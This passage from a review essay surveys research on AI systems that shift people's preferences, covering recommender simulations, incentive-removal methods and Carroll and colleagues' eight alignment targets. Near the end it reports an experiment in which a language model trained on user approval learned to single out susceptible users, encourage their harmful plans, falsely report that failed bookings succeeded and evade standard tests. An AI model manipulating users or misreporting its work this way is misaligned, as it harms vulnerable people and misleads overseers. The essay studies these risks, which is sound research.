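Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. For left-wing and right-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side the user was on, and much of the second quarter showing articles from the other side. In the second half, it showed articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It showed centrists, whom it could not usefully polarise, what they already liked. The same phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

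A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck to the source with the best record. A company could apparently have avoided the manipulation with little loss of reward, yet training repeatedly produced it. The comparison is imperfect because the random phase also shows people some articles from the opposing side.

The experiment is good evidence that standard training can find a way to exploit people's reactions if there is one. It can't show that real users react this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the reaction into the simulation.

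### Predicting and penalising shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies check how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. A company would train a model to predict these changes, using records of what people saw and chose. It could then simulate how preferences would change under the new recommender.

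The researchers judged the predicted shifts against the person's initial preferences and against the preferences the person would develop if a recommender picked items at random. The second standard approximates the inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed had the AI system done nothing. The penalised system scores the items a person chooses against their current, initial and baseline preferences, and maximises the sum of the three scores.

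The simulated users followed a version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, so they drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Some tastes also made users more predictable, and therefore more profitable. The table gives average scores over 1,000 runs, and rounding causes small differences in the sums.

| How the chosen items score | Short-sighted system | Long-sighted system | Long-sighted system with penalty |
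|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-sighted system was the most engaging, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less.

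The researchers trained the penalised system to maximise this sum, so its high score is not surprising. The method also worked when they trained the system only on their learned model of users, which is more impressive. That system scored 15.52 when tested on the original simulated users. The penalty also cut engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might disagree.

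A random feed is a questionable stand-in for doing nothing, because in the simulation it also shifted users' tastes, towards the opposite of those the other systems encouraged. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a system may be penalized when someone discovers jazz through a recommendation and loves it. The researchers accepted this for the sake of caution. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have.

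Tests on real platforms have not settled that question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests, published in 2019, of reinforcement learning in YouTube's recommender. Watch time changed by less than 1 per cent. Those tests compared successive versions of one component and measured viewing, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone's tastes changed.

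*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) raises another difficulty in its analysis of a field experiment. If a platform temporarily shows people more of one kind of content, the recommender learns from their responses and may keep their feeds different afterwards. People could then continue to click differently even if their tastes have not changed. Researchers have also begun to look for manipulation by language models trained on user feedback.

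### Removing the reward for changing people

A penalty requires a judgement about which changes are safe. A different approach tries to ensure that the system gains nothing from changing preferences. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent the problem with a diagram in which each arrow means "affects":

```
posts ─────────────────────→ clicks
  │                            ↑
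  └──────→ opinions ───────────┘
```

The posts a system chooses affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others, and indirectly, by changing opinions. Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its choice, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path runs through opinions here, so an incentive to control them is possible but not certain.

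Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a score that ignores the path through opinions. In simplified form, ordinary training ranks an action a by the expression on the left, and their method ranks it by the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_{\bar a})]$$

U is the reward, Z_a is the person's preferences after action a, and Z_ā is the preferences they would have had after a default action. If Maya's tastes would have stayed the same under the default action, the rants now score 30 × 0.4 = 12, because the calculation leaves out the taste she acquired. The gardening videos that suit her still score 18.

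The system can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. It would earn 10 by the short path and 1 by the long one. With the new score, it takes the long path, but if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short one. Similarly, if Maya came to love rants for her own reasons, the app would start to show them.

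Preferences can still change as a side effect, because posts still influence opinions and the method removes only the reward for exploiting that influence. Suppose the content that most interests someone, given their present views, also tends to radicalise them. The system will recommend it because it interests them now, and they will become more radical even though the system gets no reward for that change.

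This happened in a milder form when Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation. Their method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes more drift even with no incentive to. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

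The new score is also hard to calculate. To observe it directly, researchers would need to see how Maya responds to a month of rants while keeping the preferences she would have had without seeing them. Beyond a single step, no experiment can do this without further assumptions, so developers would have to rely on a simulation.

A simpler version learns a model of the person's preferences, freezes it and uses it to reward the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics without prompting would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had proposed several remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most such remedies do not carry over to recommenders,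 because a recommender has to learn from people's clicks, which depend on the preferences it may be changing.

### Keeping preferences where they started

Krueger and colleagues had pointed out that a system with no incentive to change preferences differs from one with an incentive to preserve them. They thought having no incentive to change preferences was often better, because a good argument should be able to change someone's mind. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied systems that have an incentive to preserve preferences.

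They represent a person's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, written p and q. The person's rating of an item is p · q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. After seeing an item, the person's preferences become

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t\cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

The number η measures how easily the person changes, and ∝ means that the arrow changes direction but keeps its length of 1. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

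Suppose η is 0.2 and an item starts 60 degrees from Maya's preferences, so she rates it 0.5. After she has seen it ten times, the angle has shrunk to about 16 degrees and her rating has risen to 0.96. A recommender can therefore get high ratings while learning hardly anything about her, by finding something she likes slightly and showing it repeatedly.

Dean and Morgenstern instead reward the system for keeping the person's preferences close to their initial direction. Repeatedly showing the closest item would gradually pull the person towards it, so they mix items at random to make the pulls cancel out. If Maya's preferences lie midway between cookery and travel, 30 degrees from each, showing her equal amounts of both keeps her roughly where she is. If they were 60 degrees from each, a small lean towards one would grow with the same mix.

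The method also requires the system to know the person's initial preferences, and the proof assumes that people become less easily influenced over time. Dean and Morgenstern showed that a system could in principle work out the initial preferences from ratings, but left noisy ratings to later work.

In their model, only recommendations change people. In real life, Maya might take up running because a friend does. That would lower the system's score, and the system could raise it again by steering her back to her old interests. This would be lock-in, which means preserving the preferences a person held at one moment against later changes of mind.

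As a compromise, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total. When preferences can't be observed directly, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. A limit allows some influence, but somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and the baseline raises the same problems as before.

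### Assistants that hold people back

A system can also make people slower to change their minds without being rewarded for it. Tomašev and colleagues modelled this in July 2026 with 1,000 simulated users, each with a personal AI assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values. A second list represents the values that would serve the user best in current conditions, and it drifts over time or jumps suddenly. Users learn from experience, imitate their neighbours and explore a little at random.

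Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, which lags behind because it averages over the past. It also pulls the user towards that estimate. The paper calls the strength of this pull "alignment strength", although it measures influence over the user, not how well the assistant serves them. For a single user, without imitation or exploration, the equations are

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

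V is the user's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that would serve the user best. The dots mean rates of change. The pull has strength α, the user learns at rate w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ.

If E moves at a steady speed v, the user and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, but both trail behind. The estimate trails the user by v/λ, so it pulls the user back with a force of αv/λ. To keep up despite this, the user has to be further from E, where the pressure to learn is stronger. The gap settles at

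$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the paper's default values of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, this gives the following gaps.

| Pull, α | Updating rate, λ | Gap between the user and the best values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

When conditions keep changing, any fixed pull leaves the user worse off, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that the best pull is as close to zero as possible. An assistant that updates its estimate quickly does much less harm. If conditions stay the same, the estimate eventually catches up with the user and the pull disappears.

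The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that the assistant can only draw people towards their past and that learning from experience always draws them towards better values. A real assistant might also tell its user something useful about how the world has changed, and then a stronger influence could help.

After a sudden jump, strongly influenced users took much longer to recover. In one simulation with a very large jump, users with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new norms and kept relying on their assistants, which still agreed with them. The single-user equations suggest that these users would eventually recover, but slowly. With the default learning rates, half of the gap closes in about 14 steps with no pull, 25 with a pull of 0.1 and 80 with a pull of 0.5.

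The delay can also spread to society if institutions partly follow what people already value. If institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people learn, social norms in the paper's equations move at half the speed of outside conditions when assistants exert no pull, and at a third the speed of outside conditions when the pull and the updating rate are both 0.1.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user is out of step with current conditions, an assistant should both weaken its pull on the user and update its estimate faster. If it only weakens the pull, its outdated estimate can pull the user back later. But to follow this advice, the assistant has to know which values would serve the user best, which is harder than knowing what the user wants. The paper acknowledges that resisting a social change is sometimes right, but in the model, someone who rightly resists scores the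 same as someone who has failed to keep up.

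## 2024: eight alignment targets compared

Every method for limiting influence has to judge the outcome by somebody's preferences. Dean and Morgenstern's recommender uses the ones a person starts with, and Farquhar and colleagues' score uses the ones the person would have had after a default action. Carroll and colleagues compared eight choices of which preferences to use within one model, and asked what a system would do if it optimised each one perfectly. They found that all eight either reward influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

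### A decision process in which the person changes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the version that Carroll and colleagues propose, has one for each state of mind the person could be in:

$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\ R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\rangle$$

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. θ is the person's state of mind, which includes any preferences, beliefs, moods or anything else in them that affects how they score what the system does. Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could bring about. T gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, so one action can change both. R_θ is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives a step.

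The model also includes how someone in one state of mind would score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober driver can object in advance to a friend handing over the car keys at midnight, when the driver will be drunk and want them.

For each θ, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of R_θ. If one policy is best for every θ, developers can use it. Otherwise the process is normatively ambiguous, and developers have to choose an alignment target before "the best policy" is defined. In the model, a target is a function U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ, including the person's states of mind. Carroll and colleagues prove that choosing U turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states record the history so far. The new mathematics is therefore mainly useful for comparing choices of U.

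The paper's main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

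Ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, even when he would enjoy it, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even when he would hate it. No policy is best according to both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that a system changed Bob, we need to know what he would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline. They assume a policy, π_noop, that always does nothing ("no operation"), and they look at how likely each sequence of states of mind is under it. A policy influences the person if it makes those probabilities different. An objective creates an influence incentive if this is true of every best policy π*:

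$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This definition also counts side effects as influence, as well as preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. Suppose developers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change people. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams would show no incentive to control anyone, because the system gains nothing from the change. But every optimal policy still changes people, so the broader definition counts this as influence. That makes it useful for someone who wants to know what will happen to users, but it can't show whether the system was exploiting the change or merely causing it.

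### Scoring each moment as the person feels it

Recommenders that learn from clicks score each moment by the person's state of mind at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\cdots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

This target is appealing because the person living through a moment is the one who enjoys or suffers it. In Bob's case, though, it favors showing him conspiracy theories at every step over doing nothing whenever the number of steps, H, is at least 3. The first theory scores −100 because he is still his ordinary self when he sees it, and each later one scores 100 because by then he likes them. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing.

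| Horizon, H | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob is better off if these numbers are right, but this requires the two Bobs' scores to be on the same scale. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty with Aneri's jobs. If we multiply all of the conspiracy theorist's scores by 0.05, his preferences stay the same, but each later video adds only 5, which is less than the 10 from doing nothing, so the incentive disappears at every horizon.

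The defender could also say that if ordinary Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first video a score far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

They also found that maximizing real-time reward can override a preference the person holds in every state of mind. Suppose someone starts in a state where being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0. Influence moves them to a state where the same two things score 25 and 20. In both states they would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving them alone scores 50. Influencing them nine times and leaving them alone at the last step scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the system influences them. If the numbers measured happiness, some people would accept the result. Carroll and colleagues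 think the system should respect a judgement the person holds in every state of mind, which seems right for scores that come from asking people what they want.

### Long and short horizons

Bob's case is an instance of a general pattern. The theorem covers processes with finitely many states and no randomness, in which the person has only two possible states of mind. They start in θ₀ and move to θ_Δ only if the system takes a particular action, after which they can't go back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. Influence is then part of every best policy, for any long enough horizon, if some policy π satisfies

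$$\bar r(\pi,s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

Here ε is a positive number, s₀ is the starting state of the world, s′_Δ is its state just after the change, and Π₀ is the set of policies that never change the person. In words, the system will change the person if it can eventually get a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the original one. The proof works because making the change loses a fixed amount of score, while the advantage grows by more than ε with each step, so it eventually exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same, with averages of 100 and 10.

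The theorem applies equally to changes that most people would welcome, such as when a piano pupil comes to love practising and gives higher scores than before. A system maximising real-time reward over a long period therefore cannot be relied on to leave people as they are when a changed person would be easier to please.

Shortening the horizon protects Bob, but it doesn't protect someone whom a system can change in a single step that scores well. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a good reaction at first and then makes people disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose a reader who trusts the feed scores a news story 5 and clickbait 6. After a single piece of clickbait, they score news 2 and clickbait 1 from then on. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait because it scores higher. A system that plans two steps ahead starts with news,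 because news followed by clickbait would score 11 in total, while clickbait followed by news would score 8. If it plans afresh at every step, it keeps showing news, but if the interaction has a fixed end, it shows clickbait last. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

A longer horizon gives the system time for slower kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them, but it also reveals their delayed harms. In one constructed case, doing nothing scores 1 at every step, while influencing the person scores −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence scores higher in total than doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A company that lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait may also give the system a reason to build up addictive use.

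A system's horizon can be hard to identify. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how long it expected the whole viewing session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a recommender is repeatedly retrained on fresh data, and its estimates are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. They add that real platforms change constantly and also filter what the recommender picks, so nobody knows how close they come to this.

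### Serving the preferences a person started with

Initial reward scores every step by the person's first state of mind. The rationale is that if later changes of mind don't affect the score, the system might seem to have no reason to cause them. Using this target resembles learning someone's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them over a long period.

It can fail by keeping the person as they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he happens to recover. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will ask for more of the same. In a less extreme case, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns what he wants. The chatbot keeps encouraging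 them, though he might have come to question them without it.

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it and scores that life −10 at every step, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is still to make him a poet and then urge him on indefinitely. The policy would be the same even if he scored that life −1,000 at every step, because the objective doesn't count his later scores.

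This example is less clear-cut than Bob's. Some people knowingly choose a calling that makes them miserable, and a friend who pushed Derek to write for a year might be doing him a favour. An assistant that was still pushing after he had asked it for years to stop would be much harder to defend.

### The eight targets

The table lists all eight targets. In the formulas, r_t(θ) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to step t, θ₀ is their first state of mind, and θ_H is their last. P₀ is a probability under the inaction baseline. Sums run over all the steps.

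| Target | What the system maximises | Motive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Rewards producing a person who approves of everything that happened |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Ignoring later changes should remove any reason to cause them | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate |
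| Natural-shift reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) r_t(θ) | People should be free to develop as they would have without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would alone, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | With influence ruled out, real-time reward should be safe | Often permits only doing nothing |
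| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changing people | Immediate influence such as clickbait, and less capable systems |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*) | One state of mind, θ*, is the right judge | Somebody has to choose θ*, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| Pareto rule | No total: a policy that every θ likes at least as much as doing nothing, and that cannot be better for one θ without being worse for another | The system should leave no version of the person worse off | Often permits only doing nothing |

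The second table shows what a perfect optimiser would do in the three examples. Bob starts as his ordinary self, Derek starts as an ambitious man who isn't writing, and the reader starts out trusting the feed. In the reader's example, "doing nothing" means showing news. The horizon is at least three steps for Bob and at least two for Derek and the reader.

| Target | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
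| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Push him to write, then stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | Do nothing | Push him to write | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Do nothing | Push him to write | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Push him to write | Clickbait once, then news |
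| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto rule | Do nothing | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because earlier states of mind don't count. Even with one step to go, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, because he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges it. With Derek, the system stops influencing him at the last step so that he becomes ambitious again and looks back on his time as a poet with approval.

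Natural-shift reward, which resembles one part of the earlier penalty on shifts in recommenders, doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the system evaluates his whole life by that ambition. It might be better to use what Derek would want in a privileged state of mind, such as when calm and fully informed. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers can find out what he would want in that state, and if he still wanted to be a poet, the result would be the same.

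The eight targets do not include Pettigrew's weighted sum. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward, but worry that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans. They also looked briefly at rules for sharing benefits fairly between a person's different selves, and did not find that these necessarily handled influence better.

Carroll and colleagues match the targets to existing training methods more loosely. Having raters judge a chatbot's whole answer after reading it resembles final reward, which would explain why training can encourage flattery. If each answer is a separate step, the same procedure looks myopic. Both comparisons assume that the system can work out a person's state of mind, that different people change in similar ways and that training covers enough situations. Without these assumptions, the reward model mixes judgements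 from many people in many states of mind, and they think such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance by accident.

### A veto for every version of the person

The Pareto rule is one of two targets that Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, along with constrained real-time reward. Unlike the constrained target, it allows influence if every version of the person would rather have it than no system at all. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total score of policy π as judged by someone in state of mind θ. The policy must satisfy

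$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

If several policies pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one state of mind and at least as good for all the rest.

Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant could encourage either career, or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule lets the assistant encourage either career.

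The rule also has the technical advantage that each version of the person compares having the system with not having it on their own scale, so nobody has to decide whether one self's 10 means the same as another's. It extends Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge should be one people judge beneficial both before and after it.

A single objection is enough to block a policy. Bob's ordinary self rejects every policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so the system must do nothing. Alice's earlier self might prefer no assistant to one that orders fast food, and her later self might prefer no assistant to one that refuses to. Both policies would then be blocked, though the assistant could still book her medical appointments if both selves welcomed that.

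The rule also gives a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. Suppose the system could show Bob fact-checks. Ordinary Bob prefers them to doing nothing, scoring them 20 against 10. The conspiracy theorist scores them −150, below his −100 for doing nothing. The rule therefore forbids the fact-checks, even though Bob will become a conspiracy theorist only if the system makes him one. Developers could ignore objections from selves that only manipulation would create, but they would then have to define manipulation, which the rule was meant to avoid.

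Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction and so "collapses alignment into triviality". They are probably right about most realistic settings, where people's possible selves disagree about a great deal. But they are wrong that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction always passes the first test, but it fails the second in Taylor's case, because Taylor would rate encouraging either career above inaction in every state of mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That may be good advice for a feed full of conspiracy theories, but it is less convincing for an assistant that helps people give up smoking.

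### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. If the trainer nudges her, she exercises and feels energised, and then scores nudges 100 and being left alone −100. The energised Diana would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

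These are exactly Bob's numbers, and the two people change in the same way, so any target that depends only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. Under such a target, if the system should nudge Diana, it should also show Bob conspiracy theories. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled at what the system does to Bob.

We could reject one of these intuitions. Diana may have good reasons to rest, and Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her could be paternalistic. We could also object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, perhaps that conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana can see what the trainer is doing. This objection seems correct, and it supports their conclusion. Someone has to decide that truth or openness matters and add it to the model, since it can't be inferred from the scores. Developers could do this by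 hand for one trainer or one feed, but a general assistant will meet thousands of such cases, most of them unforeseen.

Keswani and colleagues reached a similar view from their study of kidney allocation. They think whether an AI system should follow people's earlier or later choices depends on why the choices changed.

### Limits of the model and later extensions

The comparison assumes that the developers know how a person would score every step in every state of mind, and how each action would change them. In practice, a system would have to learn this from many people and assume that they change in similar ways. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming perfect knowledge strengthens their negative result, since the problem remains even with it. But without it, some of the targets are much harder to use. Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and the Pareto rule require a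 prediction of life without the system, and the Pareto rule also needs scores from people who don't yet exist.

It is also unclear what doing nothing means. Social media researchers have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat news as inaction because a feed based on upvotes might show it by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait had been the default, constrained real-time reward would have required the system to disillusion the reader, because the reader would have become disillusioned anyway. For Alice's assistant, doing nothing could mean that it stays silent or that she uses a different assistant.

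The model is also limited because its reward function scores what happens in the world but not changes from one state of mind to another. Someone might enjoy watching clever political videos and still not want an app to change their politics. In the model, they can express that objection only by giving the videos a lower score, which makes it look as if they don't enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the changes, which would represent meta-preferences directly.

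Kanwal and Tran take up this suggestion by adding constraints based on meta-preferences. They also divide the person's state of mind into preferences, θ, and beliefs, b:

$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t)$$

Here x is the state of the world and a is the system's action. The new term m is how the system presents information and asks questions, which its designers control. A developer could use this model to represent the difference between Alice hearing that her diagnosis was wrong and Alice coming to care less about her health. It might also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if his new preference depends on false beliefs and hers doesn't. But the system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly. Kanwal and Tran offer their model as a sketch to build on.

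A forum post, *static vs dynamic alignment*, reduces the choice to two. A system with static alignment follows the desires people had when it was trained, and one with dynamic alignment follows their current desires. The post argues that static alignment is more likely to result from training because it is simpler to produce, but that dynamic alignment is better because it adapts when people change. Charlie's therapy chatbot illustrates the case against static alignment. Bob's example shows that dynamic alignment also has a danger, since a system that plans to satisfy whatever people will want at each future moment is maximising real-time reward.

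The same problem can arise with groups, whose shared preferences also change. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system that serves the group could have an incentive to make its members more alike. Carroll and colleagues found this possibility in a 2013 model of collective choice by Parkes and Procaccia, in which the best policy can begin with actions that everybody dislikes if these bring people's later preferences into agreement.

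## Since 2023: experiments on whether AI systems change what people want

Carroll and colleagues wrote their example so that Bob turns into a conspiracy theorist in one step. Since 2023, researchers have tested how far AI systems change real people. They have found effects lasting from minutes to weeks, but few researchers measured preferences directly.

### Beliefs, attitudes, behaviour and preferences

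Suppose Alice has talked to her assistant about food for a month. She may now think fast food is less harmful than she used to (a changed belief), say in a survey that people worry too much about diet (a changed stated attitude), or order more burgers (changed behaviour). Or she may have come to prefer burgers to salad, which is a changed preference.

Any of these can happen without the others. Alice might order burgers only because the assistant makes it easy, and go back to salad once the assistant is gone. She might also answer the survey by repeating something she just read on her screen. To show that her preference has changed, a researcher would have to see her choose burgers when salad is just as easy to get and the assistant is not involved. To show that the change is fundamental, the researcher would also have to check that her beliefs about food have stayed the same.

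### Moral judgements that shift without any AI influence

People's answers can change even when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues reversed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers when asked the same questions again about who should get a kidney. The researchers also tested how this affects AI models that learn from such answers. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the sessions got further apart.

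The researchers compared 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable with 153 people for whom both were unstable. They trained a neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. They also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's pooled answers. This reduced the gap to 5 points, but the pooled model predicted individuals in both groups less accurately than the neural network did.

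Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, errors rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four sessions they trained on.

Keswani and colleagues propose three mechanisms. Some participants relied more and more on the fact they thought most important, perhaps because they were tired or were working out what they believed. Others kept weighing many facts in much the same way but reversed their answers to particular scenarios. A third group kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. They answered faster than the second group, which may mean they thought less about each case.

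Without a comparison group, researchers who compare people before and after they use an AI system could mistake this kind of instability for the system's influence. The kidney study lasted days and used hypothetical patients, so it is a poor guide to how much people's everyday preferences would drift over a year.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn through training to exploit people if that earned approval, the same question the recommender simulations had raised about clicks. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, over several rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models.

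In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The model gave safe advice at first but learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through.

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot rewards bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from what the conversation revealed about their character, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, because those tests contained few of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

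Two remedies partly failed. The researchers mixed examples from safety datasets into the training, but this made little difference to the therapy chatbot even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

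Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how easily real people change. It shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of susceptible people, if they exist. Later studies have confirmed one of the experiment's assumptions, that real users reward answers that may not be good for them.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

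In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to suggest continuations favouring one side.

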